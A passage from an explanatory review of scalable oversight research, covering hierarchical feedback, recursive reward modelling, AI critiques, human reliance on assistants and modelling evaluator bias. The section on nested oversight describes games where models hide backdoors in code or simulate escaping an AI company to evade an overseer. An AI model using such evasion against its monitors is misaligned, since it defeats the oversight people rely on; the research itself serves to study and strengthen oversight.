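Yan and Lipton prove this by imagining two worlds in which the system has to choose between arguments A and B. In the first, every version of A is worth an extra amount C, and in the second, every version of B is. Comparisons between versions of the same argument come out the same in both worlds, so they can't be used to determine which world the system is in. An algorithm that chooses A based on these comparisons will lose C on every essay in the second world, however many comparisons it collects.

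A possible way around this is to have evaluators compare paragraphs that make different arguments, such as one about roads and one about trams. Neither paragraph exceeds the limit, and the result would expose the missing difference. The proof assumes that evaluators compare only attempts at the same argument, although Yan and Lipton's printed algorithm for comparisons seems to allow pairs with different arguments. It is less clear that people could judge such pairs sensibly, since the value of an argument depends partly on the rest of the essay.

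The more natural remedy is to have evaluators compare plans, which here are lists of ten arguments. Yan and Lipton's second algorithm first collects comparisons of written-out arguments and trains the low-level policies on them. It then keeps those policies fixed while it collects comparisons of plans and trains the high-level policy. Yan and Lipton also show that developers should skip the comparisons of plans whenever the comparisons of written-out arguments already cover everything that distinguishes one plan from another.

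### Judging a plan by how the system would carry it out

An evaluator who compares two plans has to imagine the essays that would come from them. Yan and Lipton consider having the evaluator judge each plan either as the current low-level policies would execute it or as if they executed every part perfectly.

An evaluator who imagines perfect execution can choose a different plan from one who considers the system's current execution. Suppose plan A relies on a subtle economic argument and plan B on familiar arguments. If written perfectly, A would be worth 1,500 points and B 1,400, so the first evaluator picks A. But the system handles the economics badly, so at present A would be worth 900 and B 1,200, and the second evaluator picks B.

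Judging plans by how well the system currently executes them gives the right training signal, but the evaluator has to know how well the system writes each kind of argument and may be wrong about this. The evaluator also has to update this knowledge whenever the low-level policies improve. The second algorithm reduces this burden because the low-level policies have stopped changing by the time anyone compares plans. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance might supply the knowledge but leave the method to future research.

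Plans are much easier to judge under idealised execution, because the evaluator needs no knowledge of the system. However, this biases judgments towards plans that the system can't carry out. The bias is systematic, so collecting more comparisons of plans doesn't remove it. Training the low-level policies further does reduce it, because their work gets closer to the perfect execution that the evaluator imagines.

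The effect appears in the guarantees. If $N_l$ is the number of low-level comparisons and $N_h$ the number of high-level ones, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to

$$N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2} \quad \text{(current execution)}$$

$$N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2} \quad \text{(idealised execution)}$$

With 10,000 low-level comparisons, and ignoring constants, the first term is 0.01 for current execution and 0.1 for idealised execution. Reducing the idealised term to 0.01 would take 100 million comparisons. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus 4 times as many for current execution. Evaluators therefore save effort when judging plans but need to make many more comparisons of drafts.

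These rates are upper bounds, so idealised feedback may do better in practice than its guarantee suggests. The constants are also too large to ignore in practical planning. In the bound for idealised feedback, one constant grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights, and one of those weights, the goal bonus, is at least 4,000. The rates are useful for comparing how the two kinds of feedback scale, but a developer can't use them to work out how many evaluators to hire.

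### What the guarantees assume

Yan and Lipton assume that for every goal, some low-level policy reaches it with certainty. Another example from Jonsson and colleagues shows why certainty matters. Suppose the best policy for a subtask reaches its goal 60% of the time and another policy reaches it 59% of the time. Their scores differ by only 0.01. But when the second policy can no longer reach the goal, it may go in another direction, so the two could end in different places in up to 41% of cases. The high-level policy would then face a very different situation from the one it had planned for.

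Jonsson and colleagues set out two conditions that rule out such cases. Roughly, a low-level policy that scores nearly as well as the best one must also end in nearly the same states and collect nearly the same reward for the overall task. In every example they know of that meets these conditions, the best low-level policies end in a single state with probability 1. They conclude that either this kind of training is efficient only for subtasks with a definite goal, or researchers need to find other conditions that make it work.

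The model treats reaching the goal as arriving at one particular state. This fits a maze, where a door is in one place, but not an essay, where countless paragraphs make the same argument. For example, two paragraphs might both argue that the charge will clear the roads, with one assuming that half the drivers stop coming and the other that nearly all do. In the model, such differences can't affect what comes later, but in a real essay they can, which is how the contradiction between the roads and the trams in the previous section arose.

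The guarantees also depend on the rule that turns choices into goals. They show only how the trained system compares with the best one that uses the same rule, not whether ten separate arguments are a good way to build an essay. Yan and Lipton defend relying on such a rule by pointing out that people already know useful ways to divide up work, such as outlines for essays and chapters for books. However, summaries made from separate pieces of a novel lost clues that spanned more than one piece. If developers have several candidate rules, an algorithm can try them all and favour the ones that score best. But these scores are still sums of ratings of the parts, so a rule could score best even if the parts it produces contradict each other.

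When feedback consists of comparisons, Yan and Lipton assume that the reward is linear, meaning that each step's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Training only has to learn the weights, so a feature that nobody thought to include can't affect the reward, however many comparisons evaluators make. Yan and Lipton also assume that developers can instruct evaluators to put an extremely high weight on reaching the goal. In the essay, an evaluator would have to choose a clumsy paragraph that makes the right argument over a brilliant one that doesn't, virtually every time.

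The limit on what evaluators can judge is also simpler than any real one. In the model, evaluators make only random errors on outputs under 200 words and are unreliable on longer ones. Real accuracy presumably declines gradually with length and also depends on expertise.

The limit also counts only the steps in an output, not the size of the state in which those steps begin. To decide whether the tenth argument follows from the first nine, an evaluator has to read all 1,800 words of those nine. The model can represent a reward that depends on everything written so far, but an evaluator who reads only 200 words can't provide that reward.

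With ratings, a large state also makes subtasks less likely to recur, and the bound is useful when a few small subtasks recur many times, as in a maze of identical rooms. Jonsson and colleagues tested their own two-level algorithm on simulated mazes of this kind, with up to 18 × 18 rooms. The number of episodes it needed grew only with the square root of the number of rooms, while an algorithm without levels became too slow to run beyond 10 × 10. In an essay, hardly any two paragraphs start from the same text, so the system would almost never repeat a subtask unless it could recognise that different subtasks are alike.

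Yan and Lipton's paper is purely theoretical. It shows that bounded evaluators can in principle train a system whose full output they can't judge. We don't yet know whether people behave enough like these evaluators for this result to apply, or how large the bias is when people judge real plans as if they were perfectly executed.

### What recent experiments have tested

Several recent methods train systems with separate feedback for different levels. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called DIPPER for controlling robots. Its upper level proposes a sequence of subgoals, such as positions for the robot's gripper, and its lower level learns by reinforcement learning to reach them. The upper level learns from comparisons between sequences of subgoals, using direct preference optimisation, which makes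 the policy more likely to produce the chosen sequence without first training a reward model.

Yan and Lipton assume that every goal is reachable and reward the lower level for getting there. DIPPER instead penalizes the upper level for proposing subgoals where the lower level currently does much worse than it could. When the penalty was too weak, the upper level proposed subgoals that the robot couldn't reach. When the penalty was too strong, the upper level kept proposing trivial subgoals and never completed the task.

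The researchers tested DIPPER on four simulated tasks: moving through a maze, picking up and placing a block, pushing a block, and a kitchen task that included opening a microwave. They report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods. DIPPER did best on the three harder tasks, but three earlier methods beat it in the maze. A version without the penalty for hard subgoals did worse, which suggests that a plan needs to suit the abilities of the level that carries it out.

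A program, not human evaluators, labelled about 10,000 comparisons per task by checking how often the robot came close to its final goal. The label on a recorded attempt never changes, so Singh and colleagues describe the labels as independent of the lower level's changing behaviour. But each label depends on where the robot ended up, and so on how capable the lower level was at the time. A good sequence of subgoals that an early lower level failed to reach would be labelled a bad plan. The labels therefore become outdated as the lower level improves.

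*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) combines comparisons of whole attempts, groups of actions and single steps to train agents built on language models. Comparisons of whole attempts give a stable signal about success, but they make it hard to tell which part of a long attempt caused the result. The combined method outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks of long tasks. It still depends partly on comparisons of whole attempts, which an evaluator who can judge only short outputs couldn't provide.

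*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) replaces comparisons with written instructions. A person describes how an agent should behave, and the language model GPT-4o turns the description into two pieces of reward code. The high-level code covers which subtasks to do and in what order, and the low-level code covers how to do each one. In one simulated rescue task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them.

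Checking the instruction about order requires knowing what the agent delivered before, not just seeing a single delivery. An ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and action, so it can't represent this instruction unless the situation includes a record of the last delivery. Qian and colleagues found that among agents that completed the rescue task, 77% of those trained with two-level rewards followed the instruction perfectly, compared with 12.5% of those trained with a single reward.

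They also showed videos of the agents to 30 people, half of whom saw the rescue task and half a cooking task. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the agents followed the instructions overall, the rescue agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.64 and the other rescue agents 3.46. Both sets of rescue agents got similar scores for avoiding hazards, so the advantage came mainly from the order of deliveries. These ratings weren't used in training. The rescue task took only about 80 steps, so participants could watch an agent's whole performance, which the evaluators in Yan and Lipton's model can't do.

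## Using trained AI evaluators to help people judge stronger systems

Developers can give the evaluator an AI assistant instead of dividing the work. For the essay about charging drivers, the assistant could read all 2,000 words and report that, according to the third argument, many drivers will stop coming, but according to the seventh, nearly all will continue. The evaluator can check each half of this report by reading one 200-word argument.

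Training the assistant also takes human judgement, so the approach works only if the assistant's reports are easier to judge than the essay.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training assistants in a chain, which they called recursive reward modelling:

1. Evaluators judge a task they can handle unaided. Their feedback trains a reward model, which trains the first system.
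2. The first system helps evaluators judge outputs on a harder task, and these assisted judgements train a second system.
3. The second system helps them judge a still harder task, and so on.

Every system except the last learns to help evaluators judge the next system's work. In the city example, the first system might learn to state what a single argument assumes about drivers. An evaluator can check its answer by reading 200 words. Evaluators then use this system to help them train a second one to review whole essays. They use those reviews to train a third system to write a 20,000-word transport plan, which no evaluator reads in full.

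Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Assistants help its evaluators by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, which are all narrower than writing a novel. The researchers describe the method as a form of iterated amplification in which models learn from rewards instead of by imitation.

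The method assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This has to hold at every level. Reviewing an essay has to be easier than writing the plan, stating an argument's assumptions has to be easier than reviewing the essay, and a person has to be able to judge the stated assumptions unaided. If any of these conditions fails, evaluators further up the chain rely on help that nobody has properly checked.

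Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a one-word answer can take as much work as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. But an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer. In the earlier experiment with 5,000-token passages, evaluators could see the model's argument but still misjudged more than 40% of its answers.

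They also draw an analogy with logic. Ordinary training with a reward model is like looking for an x that passes a test φ(x), where the system proposes x and the person applies the test. Adding an assistant is like establishing that

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

which here means that there is an essay x that survives every objection y. One system proposes the essay, the assistant raises an objection, and the person decides whether the essay survives it. Each further assistant adds another "there is" or "for every", so a long chain could in principle settle very complicated questions. The analogy is generous to the assistant, though, because the formula covers every possible objection, and a real assistant raises only those it finds.

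Together, the assistants must cover everything that matters about the output. If none of them checks the transport plan's costs, training won't push the system to keep those costs realistic. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose a list of things to assess and another look for gaps in it. They leave open whether an early assistant's small mistakes would grow or fade along the chain.

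### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

The simplest assistant points out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of short texts. For example, if a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, a useful critique would point out that the kingdom is in a video game. Evaluators who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than evaluators working alone. When people had deliberately written misleading summaries, assisted evaluators also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

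Most of the flaws that assisted evaluators reported came directly from the model, and there were about as many of these as unassisted evaluators found in total. This implies that assisted evaluators found only about half as many flaws on their own as unassisted evaluators did. They may have had fewer left to find, or searched less. The experiment counted flaws, and finding more of them doesn't guarantee a better verdict on the whole summary.

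The same model learned both to write summaries and to criticise them, so the critic should have had access to all the information the writer had. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, the models could often detect that a summary was flawed without naming the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting and naming flaws closed as models grew. Critiques therefore don't give an evaluator all the information the model has about a summary's flaws.

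Critiques can also be wrong, so someone has to judge them. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and whether criticising that second critique is easier still. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Each test had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each level.

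At the first level, a participant answered the question. At the second, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, then wrote a critique ending in an answer of their own. At the third, a participant read two such critiques as well as the original answers. At the fourth, a participant also read two critiques of critiques. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average time at each level.

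| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 67.2% (14.2 min) |
| Mathematics | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 93.8% (14.1 min) |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8 min) | 78.7% (13.9 min) | 84.4% (10.3 min) | – |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% (16.7 min) | 75.0% (16.0 min) | 79.7% (15.0 min) | – |
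| Civil service exam | 69.7% (16.3 min) | 84.4% (15.5 min) | 85.9% (12.6 min) | – |

Accuracy rose at every level, and time mostly fell. But people at higher levels also had more of other people's work to draw on. In the English test, a critique of critiques required two answers, two critiques and a final judgement, which took about 87 minutes altogether. The researchers therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took similar effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among people answering the question directly by 2 to 9 percentage points. They were never more than 4 points ahead of a vote among people writing critiques, which is fewer than three questions out of 64, and the two tied in Chinese reading. The first round of criticism clearly helped, but there is little evidence that the second did.

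The same participants then judged AI outputs on harder mathematics and English questions. A small (7B) and a large (72B) version of the language model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers, critiques and critiques of critiques, and the participants did only the final step.

| Test and model | Model alone | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
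| Mathematics, small | 46.1% | 43.8% (23.2 min) | 53.1% (22.9 min) | 56.3% (23.9 min) | 54.7% (16.6 min) |
| Mathematics, large | 63.3% | 43.8% (23.2 min) | 68.8% (25.4 min) | 70.3% (21.3 min) | 65.6% (22.9 min) |
| English, small | 52.3% | 34.4% (22.4 min) | 59.4% (17.6 min) | 67.2% (18.1 min) | 64.1% (16.5 min) |
| English, large | 65.6% | 34.4% (22.4 min) | 67.2% (16.6 min) | 64.1% (15.5 min) | 71.9% (16.9 min) |

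People who were worse than the model at answering could often improve on its answers by judging them, which recursive oversight requires. The extra levels helped less consistently. In three of the four rows, accuracy fell at the last level, though only by the equivalent of one to three questions in 64.

A more serious limitation is that Wen, Lou and colleagues left out questions the model always got right or always got wrong. This excluded systematic errors, which are the ones an evaluator most needs help with. When a model makes the same mistake every time, both of its answers will contain the mistake, and its critiques may well support it.

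When AI models did every step themselves, critiques seldom improved on the original answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Gemma 2 9B ended up with the right answer 42% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 56% of the time. Given two wrong answers, they reached the right one 14% and 1% of the time, respectively. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

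### How many levels of oversight

A chain of assistants can fail at any link, so each added link brings another chance of failure. Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied nested oversight, in which a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. They treat each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, called Houdini.

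The players have Elo scores, as in chess, and the difference between the scores gives the chance that the Guard wins:

$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{Houdini}} - E_{\text{Guard}})/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each AI model gets one score for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini. The researchers assume both scores depend on the model's general ability. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game and its score stays flat. The score then rises in a straight line until further ability no longer helps.

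Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of the same ability. The developers want to oversee a system whose general ability is 800 points above that of their best trusted system. If they try in one step, the Guard's advantage covers half the gap, and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each game is even, but the Guards have to win both, so the chance of success is 25%. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard wins 76% of the time, and the chance that all four win is 33%. Adding more steps makes each game easier for the Guard but gives the chain more chances to fail, and the overall chance of success starts to fall.

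The best number of steps therefore depends on how much the game favours the Guard. As the Guard's advantage becomes very large, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of general ability. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, intermediate steps don't help, so a single step is best.

Engels and colleagues estimated the scores by having language models play four games. In one, a model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code. The others were the party game Mafia, a simulated escape from an AI company, and debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. For each game, they calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps, when the target system was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

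| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The more encouraging result for debate is that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

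These percentages are specific to the games and to models that the researchers prompted to deceive. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a flaw that one Guard misses could affect how well the next one works. All the Guards were AI models, so the estimates don't include the mistakes people make when they use an assistant.

### How people use an assistant

People who get advice from an assistant can trust it too little or too much. Under-reliance means they still give a wrong answer when the assistant has the right one. Over-reliance means a wrong assistant leads them to do worse than they would have alone.

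In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Part of the original gain could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

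Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. They recruited 192 people and gave each four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had got exactly three of each person's four questions right when asked directly beforehand, but the participants knew only that it was correct most of the time. They answered, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and answered again.

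Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%. On the 192 questions the model got wrong, participants reached the correct answer 72 times. In 20 of these cases, the model had given the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

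Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it made them less inclined to adopt the model's view and more accurate when that view was wrong. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

A second study tested whether more time and outside sources would help. It paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation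 bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an answer one already leans towards.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success by changing what people saw and which cases they judged. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was factually accurate. The team built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

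However, the fact-checker was only 60.5% accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the human majority was 71.3% accurate. Using human judgements for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tested nine ways of helping people judge the difficult sentences, using about 72 people per group. Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other display gave a statistically significant improvement. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not measurably lower it on the others.

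When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were even more accurate on sentences it had got right (84 to 86%). But they did significantly worse than unaided people on sentences it had got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance on the fact-checker, but they then did no better than unaided people, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

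In a larger follow-up with search results and quotations, a majority vote reached 84.5% accuracy on the difficult sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. This benefit did not last once people from the same pool had more practice. Individuals working alone were then right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

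Sending only low-confidence cases to people also limits what they can correct. Based on the published accuracies, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so no person would see them. Even if people judged the 280 sentences sent to them perfectly, the combined system would be about 93.5% accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues tried similar methods on a wider range of safety questions. Their results suggest that the potential gain is large but hard to achieve. On 12.7% of the questions, a majority of three unaided people was right while Claude Sonnet, one of the two AI models tested, was wrong. Always knowing which to trust would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. People also complemented a model better than another model did, because the two models had more mistakes in common with each other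 than with people.

Besides the subtask method described earlier, they tested a display of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from deferring to its top answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Even when the correct answer was on the list, people rarely chose it over Sonnet's mistaken top answer, doing so only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset.

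Assistance had a similar effect on people checking whether an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans unaided, 81.2% with the list of candidates and 84.9% with the subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. These comparisons are also observational.

Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence didn't achieve the potential gain either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the chosen rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

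The DeepMind team tested their method on a single task, using a fact-checker whose confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. They chose their cut-off from a small range that worked best on the same sentences they reported results for, so the gain looks slightly larger than it would on new sentences. Their method may well suit fact-checking, but developers can't assume it will transfer to judging deception or unsafe plans.

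### Can AI systems judge research proposals?

An assistant is most valuable where people find judging difficult, as in research. Leike and colleagues imagined one system that runs experiments and writes a paper and another that reviews it, and they expected reviewing to be much easier than doing the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred.

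Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their preference. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

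The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. If so, training might correct this, but it would need reliable human preferences, which were hard to obtain even for the benchmark. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53%.

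## Modelling the mistakes in human judgements

Developers can get better judgements by splitting up tasks or giving evaluators assistants. They can also take the judgements as they are and improve the human model, which is the rule for inferring what evaluators value from what they choose. If the rule describes a mistake correctly, training can allow for it.

Preference learning can't do without such a rule. Suppose output A beats output B in 73% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the quality gap is

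$$q_A - q_B = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{0.73}{0.27}$$

which is about 1 if β = 1 and about 2 if β = 0.5. The comparisons alone can't show which value of β is right.

When β is the same for every comparison, assuming the wrong value only rescales all the scores. The ranking of outputs stays the same, although the scale affects how much weight the scores carry relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Assuming a single β does more harm when reliability varies. Suppose A beats C 73% of the time among evaluators with β = 1, and B beats C 73% of the time among rushed evaluators with β = 0.5. Then B is better than A by about 1, but a reward model that assumes β = 1 throughout will score them equally.

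*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of humans should vary with the person, the context and time, because people's knowledge, energy and motivation change as they work. β differs between people, but much of the research has focused on how it varies with the kind of feedback and the question.

### Lowering β or lowering the weight

A developer who distrusts a comparison can give it a lower β or a smaller weight w in the training loss. If Δ is the reward model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one, the two losses are

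$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -w \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a weight of 0.5, each comparison counts half as much. A 73% win rate still implies a gap of 1, but it has less influence when other comparisons conflict with it. With a β of 0.5, a 73% win rate implies a gap of 2, because noisier judgements require a larger gap to produce the same win rate.

A low β and a low weight w also behave differently during training. While the two outputs have equal scores, β = 0.1 and w = 0.1 push the scores apart equally hard. Once the chosen output leads by 3, the low β pushes about nine times as hard as the low weight. At β = 0.1, a lead of 3 gives the observed choice a probability of only 57%, so the reward model can still improve its fit by widening the gap. Lowering β therefore calls for caution, because if a group of unreliable evaluators consistently favours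 a confident tone and no other comparisons contradict them, the reward model will value that tone even more.

### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

Some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others. Someone teaching a robot can demonstrate the task by steering the robot through it, compare two of its attempts, or stop it when it goes wrong. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated a separate β for each kind of feedback. They gave people a goal, asked them to give feedback as if the goal were their own, and used their mistakes to estimate how reliable each kind of feedback was.

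In simulations, a fitted β gave better results than the usual β = 1 when feedback was very unreliable. Setting β too high harmed results much more than setting it too low. If an evaluator slips and picks an output that is worse by 1, the probability of that choice under the true scores is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 10, so at β = 10 a single slip can nearly rule out the true scores. If β is too low for an evaluator who never errs, the true scores still fit the choices as well as any others, but training is less confident about them. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who are unsure of β to choose a low value.

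Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, such as caring too much about immediate rewards. It didn't help with simulated people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Even for the biases where it helped, a fitted β often did much worse than an exact model of the bias.

In a study of seven people, the researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people got almost entirely right. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm also used β to decide which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they were unreliable.

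The same approach could help train a two-level system. Comparing plans requires people to imagine the finished essays, so β is probably lower for plans than for 200-word arguments. Developers could estimate the difference using plans for finished essays that experts have already judged. But this calibration assumes that people judge as reliably by a goal they are given as by their own.

### Setting β for a single judgement

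Comparisons of the same kind can also differ in difficulty. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an evaluator's choice is expected to match the evaluator's real values. The resulting reward models give more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods, probably because evaluators who can't check the facts judge by length or tone instead. If those comparisons count for less, the reward model learns more from the ones where evaluators could check the facts.

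Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a β based on the question alone treats everyone who faced a hard question alike, including those who answered it well. So they set β separately for each judgement. Their main example is the Linda problem from psychology. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

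In their method, an AI judge sees the question, both answers and the evaluator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice. The formula for β is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was about 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. Someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β, even though the question itself invites a mistake.

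The experiment used simulated evaluators. The researchers took about 29,000 test cases designed to trigger 29 biases and paired the correct answer to each with the answer the bias favours. In the main version, the simulated evaluators preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model. Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

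| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set using the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels per correct one, other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as β = 1. A short calculation shows that, for a single question, the reward model learns to score the correct answer higher only if the β of the correct label is more than three times the β of each biased label. Neither a fixed β nor one that depends only on the question can meet this condition, because both are the same for all four labels. On a smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues got 9.4% accuracy with a β that depended only on the question, 9.9% with a fixed β, and 54.6% with a β based on the chosen answer.

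This result isn't evidence against Singhal and colleagues' method in general, because every question in the dataset was a trap. The reward model had no easy questions from which to learn what evaluators value.

The method also depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point.

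For some biases, the judge tended to mistake the correct answer for the biased one, and the researchers fixed this using 20 labelled examples of each bias. It then identified the biased answer in 82.2% of the validation pairs. A developer who ignored the evaluators and trained directly on the judge's preferences might therefore have reached at least 67.6%, but Horter and colleagues don't report this comparison. Real evaluators know things that an AI judge doesn't, so their choices could add information, but simulated labels can't show how much.

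### Judging decisions instead of results

Changing β leaves the rest of the Bradley–Terry formula alone. Some researchers instead question what evaluators are comparing. When people compare two short clips of a system acting, most methods assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the actions fell short of the best available ones, a quantity called regret. When chance plays no part, it is

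$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where V is the most reward the system could still collect from a given situation.

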